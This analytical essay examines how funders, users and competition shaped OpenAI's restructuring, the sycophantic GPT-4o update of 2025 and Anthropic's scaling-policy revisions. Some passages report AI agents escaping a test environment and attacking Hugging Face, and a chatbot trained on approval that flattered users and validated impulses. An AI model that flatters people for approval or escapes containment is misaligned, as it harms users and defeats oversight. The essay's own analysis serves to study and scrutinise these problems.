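- Until AGI, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure remained the only cloud through which most outside developers could build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could run its other products on any cloud.
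- Microsoft's rights to models and products now lasted until 2032, including models built after AGI.
- OpenAI could release some models openly, and Microsoft could pursue AGI without OpenAI.

The agreement also took away the power of OpenAI's board to cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company had reached AGI. An independent panel must now confirm any such declaration, and Microsoft would keep its access until 2032 even if the panel did so. This change is stronger evidence of a backer's influence than the new shares are, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to issue the shares but did not otherwise need to give up that power. However, the old clause gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early, and a panel may be a more trustworthy judge.

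Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. This made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's goodwill but more dependent on rapid growth in sales, because the two contracts total $288 billion, about 14 times its revenue for 2025.

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement again in the first half of 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, although they will normally appear on Azure first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and reaching AGI will no longer end the payments. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft was promoting its own frontier models by June. Microsoft still relies heavily on OpenAI as a customer. *Bigger than Bing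 or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11 percent of the total.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Bonta and Jennings each set conditions for not opposing the conversion. Bonta's conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract with OpenAI. Jennings obtained similar commitments.

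Under the memorandum, only the foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the foundation's approval to create shares that carry a vote on directors. Investors and employees together own 74 percent of the company, but they cannot replace a cautious board as an ordinary company's shareholders could.

OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation when they decide questions of safety and security. They must weigh shareholders' financial interests only in their other decisions. Jennings describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, so the disappearance of the word "safely" from OpenAI's tax filing seems to matter less than critics feared.

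The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole organization develops and releases models. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

Before the conversion, the committee already had the power to halt a release. The memorandum makes that power harder to remove quietly, because OpenAI must tell Attorney General Bonta before making any material change to the committee's authority. A San Francisco court would settle disputes. Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year.

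The foundation could still give up its control. Its board may surrender the special shares that carry its voting rights, or consent to a change in who controls the company, as long as it gives Bonta 21 days' notice. He has no veto under the memorandum, but he could use that time to go to court.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that, under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses each model and Altman, or someone acting for him, decides whether it is safe enough to release. To stop a dangerous release, the committee would have to notice the problem and overrule the chief executive. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board tried to assert its authority in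 November 2023, but the outcome supports his point.

Besides safety, California had an economic interest in OpenAI. The memorandum mentions the company's thousands of jobs in the state and its economic contribution of more than $1 billion a year, and it commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters there. A regulator who wants a company to stay has some reason to treat it leniently, though nobody has shown that Bonta did.

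### Directors who sit on both boards

When the conversion closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this would help the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoid "fragmented governance". The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director serve only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined in that role in September 2026. By then OpenAI had put two finance executives on both boards, so nine of the foundation's 11 directors had duties to the company as well.

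Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA and Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the December 2024 plan would have. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors in both roles, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also pointed out that outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenAI is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much.

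The rule that directors may consider only the mission when safety is at stake answers part of Aprill's worry. However, someone has to decide which questions are about safety. A director who is keen for a product to succeed may see its launch date as a commercial matter, and could then weigh shareholders' interests without breaking the rule.

One reasonable argument for overlapping boards is that directors who also sit on the company's board should hear about product releases earlier. Toner and McCauley, who were outsiders to the business, learned of ChatGPT's release from social media. But Kolter's position shows that a director can get this information without a seat on the company's board, so OpenAI could have given more of its directors the same arrangement.

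Some directors also have financial stakes in OpenAI's suppliers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a highly critical review of the first year under the memorandum, notes that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the conversion. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. A director with such a stake gains when OpenAI buys more computing, whether or not the purchase serves the mission. Ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's outside interests before OpenAI lists its shares.

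### Two lawsuits

Musk's lawsuit could have reversed the conversion. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted a court order to unwind it, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and up to $134 billion in damages for OpenAI's nonprofit. His lawyers argued that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI breached it by pursuing profit. OpenAI replied that he had attached no conditions to his gifts and had himself discussed setting up a for-profit business.

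In May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that OpenAI's foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial, and that it mostly made grants. If so, the foundation spent its first several months supervising one of the world's most valuable private companies with no staff of its own.

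California's lawsuit is about safety. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued the foundation and the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

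No court has yet tested these allegations, which rest on the law of unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on the memorandum. But the attack exposed a gap in the 2025 arrangements. The agents escaped during internal testing, when there was no release to halt. The Safety and Security Committee is also responsible for overseeing how OpenAI develops its models, but OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so the committee could hardly have intervened while it was under way.

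### How much the funders' wishes explain

The end of the profit cap is weak evidence for one account over the other, because a founder who wanted capital only for the mission might also have agreed to end it.

The plan to end nonprofit control is better evidence for the dependence account, because OpenAI offered to give up its main protection for the mission while it was trying to raise money. But it is unclear whether its funders had asked for this. SoftBank's published condition covered only payouts, and it paid the last $22.5 billion of its commitment in December 2025 with the nonprofit still in control (SoftBank Group, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). Two months later it agreed to invest $30 billion more. The investors of October 2024 may have demanded an end to nonprofit control in their private contracts. If they did not, OpenAI's leaders were seeking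 more freedom from the nonprofit than their funders required, and Altman had a personal reason to want it, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed him in November 2023.

Regulation explains the May 2025 reversal better than the mission account does, since a lab following its mission would not have needed two attorneys general to persuade it to keep the nonprofit in charge. Jennings and Bonta could have gone to court, and with $20 billion depending on a year-end deadline, OpenAI could not risk a long case even if it expected to win.

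Investors got a company with ordinary shares, and the attorneys general kept a nonprofit formally in charge of it. Neither account predicts both results. The dependence account explains the shares, but it has to include the regulators' role to explain why the nonprofit kept control. The mission account cannot easily explain why OpenAI tried to move control elsewhere. Investors also valued the company at $500 billion even though a foundation could halt its products without considering their interests. They may have thought a careful foundation would protect their investment from a disaster, but the price suggests they did not expect it to use that power often.

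## The ChatGPT update that flattered users, 2025

Unlike Microsoft and SoftBank, a single ChatGPT user could not bargain with OpenAI. About 500 million people used the chatbot each week in April 2025, most of them for free, and losing any one of them would have made almost no difference to the company. But OpenAI depended on them as a group, because it needed growing use to justify its valuation and raise more money. That month it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

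Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that wins approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge its answers, rather than by improving the answers. Sycophancy can do more harm than ordinary flattery. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

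### How approval became part of the training

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

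The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

People usually rate an answer before they can know whether the advice in it was any good, so flattery can earn a thumbs-up that it doesn't deserve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total, the scores are

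honest answer: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w

flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The flattering answer scores higher once w is above 0.4, so training then teaches flattery instead of discouraging it. This may be why changes that each looked beneficial went wrong together. If w starts at 0.1 and each of three changes adds 0.12, any one of them alone leaves w at a harmless 0.22, but all three bring it to 0.46.

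### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's safety tests dealt mostly with deliberate misuse. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it required before a release measured it. The results of the automated tests looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of users who have the old version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

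OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained that the model praised them absurdly, and late on Sunday OpenAI changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday the company started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because it measured whether users were pleased, which is what OpenAI had trained the model to achieve. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore look like a success. The testers' unease was the only warning about flattery that did not depend on users' approval.

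Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They reported that the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important yardstick by April. Four employees said that users in the trial preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had said that such trials measure "usage patterns", among other things, but not that HH had done well on that measure.

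The reporters also describe a more specific warning than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH before the release. If they are right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning about a known danger, which is worse than overriding a vague sense that something was off.

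Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI restored as the default. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so it removed the flattery that had embarrassed it and left a milder form in place for months.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update can't have caused all of these cases, because Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, died before it came out. It is also hard to know how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be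 because lonely people use it more, but the result still suggests that heavy use is a bad measure of how much good a chatbot does.

### The safer model and the return of GPT-4o

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. In August 2025 it released GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's claim of significant progress over GPT-4o in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance. Psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

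OpenAI initially replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found cold. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had preferred GPT-4o and had needed more time to move their work to a new model. Although these subscribers had no contractual veto and no organization to negotiate for them, they got GPT-4o back because many of them complained at once. This gave them some of the power that Emerson thought weaker parties could gain by joining together.

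The new model soon caused commercial worries too. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by year's end. In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked for "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that these signals included the kind of one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Using such feedback had significantly increased daily use, and they report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from it.

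Their Wall Street Journal article, as quoted in ziyunli's notes, also reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on millions of daily comparisons in which users chose between two answers. Early versions that relied heavily on these comparisons improved little in science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the comparisons in later updates because people liked the model, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

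OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time going ahead despite protests, though developers could still build on the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the company's figure that 0.1 percent of users still used GPT-4o every day. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 800,000 people, a large number to disappoint but a tiny part of OpenAI's business. Because so little of its business was at stake, the removal is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a risky model that most users loved.

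### From daily use to advertising revenue

Daily use of ChatGPT mattered to OpenAI before it brought in much money directly. Free users' extra conversations used computing power, and OpenAI earned money from those users only if they later subscribed. But a growing audience helped persuade investors that the company would eventually be very profitable.

Measuring that audience also gave users a new kind of influence. Pfeffer and Salancik thought an organization was more likely to comply when it knew what the people it depended on wanted. Hundreds of millions of users can't easily tell a company what they want, but managers can get a rough idea from a chart of how many return each day. Turley said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, and that this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. The chart doesn't distinguish people who return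 out of compulsion from people who return because the chatbot is useful.

Advertising ties revenue more directly to use, since each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI had not sold ads in ChatGPT by December 2025, when Altman's code red delayed work on them. Ads reached the free version and the Go plan a few days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026).

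The April 2025 update came about ten months before the ads, so advertising revenue cannot have caused it, though the hope of such revenue might have contributed. The pressure to attract and keep users has continued since. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that keeping subscribers remained a problem.

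Several American states now accuse OpenAI of flattering users on purpose. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations to collect training data and sell subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks. ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a great mathematical discovery and told him that he needed a paid plan to develop the theory, so he bought one. Eight more states sued in October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that these states also treat sycophancy as evidence of a deliberate effort to increase engagement.

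The Brooks case shows that flattery can lead to a sale, but not that anyone at OpenAI intended it to. Florida bases its claims about OpenAI's motives for the flattery on news reports and academic studies rather than the company's internal documents. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

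### Pressure, error or sincere belief

The April release could have been an honest measurement error. OpenAI had several kinds of evidence, most of it favourable, but no test for flattery. Other researchers had neglected the subject too. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found that only 4 percent of AI companies' safety and reliability papers dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed products, such as persuasion and misinformation. They blame commercial incentives, but the share among universities' papers was 6 percent, so companies' incentives can explain only a small part of the neglect.

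However, some people at OpenAI had anticipated the danger. In 2020 its staff argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology for artificial companions, because some users had become emotionally dependent on them. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Measurement error is an even weaker explanation for what OpenAI did after April, when it knew that relying on users' approval could reward flattery.

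OpenAI's leaders may sincerely believe that people return to ChatGPT because it helps them, though a company that needs more users has a strong reason to believe that use is good for them. People often do return because it helps, and a company that ignored what adults say they want could fairly be accused of paternalism. Altman's confidence that OpenAI had fixed the worst problems had some outside support, from the Stanford psychiatrists and from MIT researchers who found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises. But the weakness in long conversations remained, and people had got into the worst trouble in those conversations.

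Pressure to increase usage best explains the later decisions, though it doesn't explain everything. OpenAI released GPT-5 almost three weeks before Raine's parents sued, even though a less flattering model risked being less popular. This is some evidence that safety affected its choices. The quick withdrawal in April isn't evidence of this, because users were complaining loudly and what they wanted was consistent with OpenAI's mission.

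The return of GPT-4o is weak evidence for the dependence account. OpenAI restored a model that it considered more sycophantic than its replacement, but only for subscribers, some of whom had practical reasons for wanting the old model. The renewed use of user signals also supports the account, but competition with Google could explain it just as well.

### A lab that sells mostly to businesses

Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. It earns most of its money from businesses and has not needed a mass audience like ChatGPT's to grow. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. A business that pays for programming help has good reason to dislike a model that praises faulty code, because the fault will cost it money later.

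However, Anthropic created its test before it released Claude to the public, so business customers can't have been the reason for it. The founders' research interests are a better explanation, which favours the mission account. The two companies also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of their customers. For example, ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, so it will have more vulnerable ones even if both companies take equal care.

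A comparison within OpenAI would be more informative, because OpenAI sells models to both businesses and consumers. If dependence on consumers encourages flattery, the models it tunes for ChatGPT should be more sycophantic than those it tunes for business customers at about the same time. The gap should also have widened after OpenAI started selling advertising.

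## Anthropic's revisions of its scaling policy, 2023–2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 centred on a promise to pause work on its models if they became dangerous faster than it could protect them. The promise is a useful test of the two accounts because Anthropic made it before anyone knew what the company would have to give up to keep it. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, and in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

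### The promise of 2023

The first version used AI Safety Levels, a scale modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models of the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to act on their own.

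Each level required security measures to stop thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which anyone needs to run it) and deployment measures to stop customers from misusing the model. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

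Anthropic also had to test its models every three months, and whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more hardware. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level. Because the next tests would come after a fourfold increase, Anthropic should have had a warning before it trained a dangerous model.

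### The changes of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, kept the pledge not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards but relaxed several related rules. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes. Anthropic extended the time between tests from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also dropped the sixfold margin, on the grounds that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now prompt only more tests and faster preparation, instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards as it had under the old rules.

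Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it broke some of the old rules in their first year. It finished one set of tests three days late, and in one area it did not design its tests to establish the required margin. These lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. Anthropic also made the policy stricter in one important way, by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

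In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also split the research threshold into one for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. But it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below.

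The next change was much shorter and looks worse. The level 3 security standard had excluded from the threats it covered only employees who were both highly sophisticated and working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections.

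Anthropic's reason was that level 3 dealt mainly with the danger of many people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that these people were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they did not change the risk much. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief could publish the weights for everybody. Anthropic could also have made it six weeks earlier, when it issued version 2.1. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

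It is unclear whether Opus 4 would have failed the old standard. If it would have, narrowing the standard let Anthropic avoid either delaying the launch or openly breaching its policy. The change is therefore evidence of commercial pressure, but that pressure could have come from rivals, customers or investors, and Anthropic still added substantial new protections for the launch.

### The end of the unilateral pause

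In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

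Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a model past the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match their safeguards. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is probably what the founders of a safety-minded lab would worry about most. Anthropic clarified only in April that it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

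In return, the new version requires Anthropic to publish more. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it grades itself against, though it calls these goals "not hard commitments". If it goes ahead with a risky model mainly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review. But Anthropic only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy itself, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose and the board approves.

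Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that if one careful company stopped development while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also blamed unclear test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that would be hard for any company to manage alone.

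The argument is right only if losing Anthropic's research and influence would raise the risk from rivals' models by more than a pause would reduce the risk from Anthropic's own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 4. A pause would then make the world more dangerous only if it pushed the rivals' contribution above 5. That could happen, but Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of either change. The company also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

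Critics noticed that Anthropic dropped the promise when it was becoming likely to matter. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Time that the rewrite showed that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

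Anthropic gave up something it had earlier said safety required, which supports the dependence account. The mission account can explain the decision only if the founders sincerely changed their minds about what pausing alone would achieve. They might have, since few governments had made the promise a rule for every company. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the change of mind removed a constraint on a business that was growing very fast. This fits Emerson's idea of cost reduction, in which people come to accept the demands of those they depend on, though it does not show that anyone at Anthropic was insincere.

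### The changes beside funding, revenue and launches

According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The table lists each main policy change with the large deal and model launch closest to it in time. Most of the earlier revenue figures are approximate.

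| Policy change | Nearest large funding | Annualized revenue | Nearest launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023: pause promise | Amazon announces up to $4 billion, 6 days later | $100 million at year's end | Claude 2, 10 weeks earlier |
| 15 October 2024: longer test interval | Amazon adds $4 billion, 5 weeks later | $1 billion at year's end | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1 week later |
| 31 March 2025: no promise to define tests for the next level | $3.5 billion round, 4 weeks earlier | $2 billion | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 weeks earlier |
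| 14 May 2025: narrower security standard | $2.5 billion credit line, 2 days later | $3 billion | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later |
| 24 February 2026: no unilateral pause | $30 billion round, 12 days earlier | $14 billion | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1 week earlier |
| 10 November 2026: research threshold met | Stock market listing, later that month | $67 billion | Claude Mythos 5.2, 1 day earlier |

This timing does not prove that money or launches caused the changes. In the year before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic launched a model or announced a large investment about once a month. If such events fell at random, about 60 percent of dates would be within two weeks of one (1 − e^(−28/30) ≈ 0.61), so the timing of a policy change would often look suspicious by chance. The strict promise of 2023 also came within a week of a very large investment.

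The May 2025 change is suspicious both for its timing and because it relaxed the standard that the new model was about to need. Anthropic already had the $30 billion when it dropped the pause in February 2026, so it did not have to drop the pause to get the money. Investors may have expected the change, but no public document shows that any of them asked for it.

### What rival labs wrote about one another

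Other labs also made their safeguards depend on what competitors did. When Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, it said some of its measures would protect society only if all the relevant companies took similar ones. Its decision to adopt them might therefore depend on what the others did. In the same month, Meta published a framework in which a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matched a rival's dangerous abilities might not reach that level.

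OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a revised Preparedness Framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It first had to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

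Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote in a footnote to version 2.0 that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause 16 months later, but the footnote had already made that promise weaker than it sounded.

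Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have very different backers, and advertising pays for most of the work at Google DeepMind and Meta. Google owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic, but it had no comparable influence over OpenAI or Meta. If the labs had loosened their rules to satisfy a particular backer, we would expect labs with other backers to have kept theirs. Competition explains the common pattern better, and it would also explain why labs that don't need outside investors wrote such clauses.

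Some of the similarity between the labs' frameworks may come from copying, since the labs read one another's, or from a shared belief that a lab achieves little by holding back alone, rather than from competition. Competition also doesn't explain the differences between the frameworks. OpenAI could lower its safeguards only after a rival had released something dangerous. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety, but its condition has been weaker since February 2026, because it no longer has to wait for a rival to do anything.

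### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The new policy's threshold for automated AI research became important within months. AI that does much of the research needed to build better AI could make every other danger arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

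Doubling here means two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, compute triples and methods become three times as efficient in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic changed this definition on 8 July 2026 so that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should detect a self-reinforcing process, and steady progress might stay steady. The distinction is sensible, but the change made the threshold harder to meet one week before 15 July, the date for which Anthropic's next Risk Report assessed its models.

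In that report, published in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public report with the private version Anthropic gave METR. Brinsa finds that Anthropic wrote in the private version that it "seems plausible" the overall factor exceeded two, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

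The public report's description of the acceleration as "less than two" was accurate, but most readers would not have guessed how close to two it was, and METR concluded that the report had understated it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. In May, METR (2026) had made the more basic criticism that the previous Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about risk.

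Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation, from August to October, in which METR's staff interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data. METR took no payment for the investigation, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

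METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main published measure, an index combining many benchmarks, gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The same analysis gave 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

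Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redactions don't show whether Anthropic feared a race or wanted to win one, since a lab with either motive would want to keep such information from its rivals.

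Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from the published part that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. She reasoned that researchers must work much more than twice as fast to double overall progress, because faster research does not bring more compute. Methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If those improvements depend equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, the labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raised her guess to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

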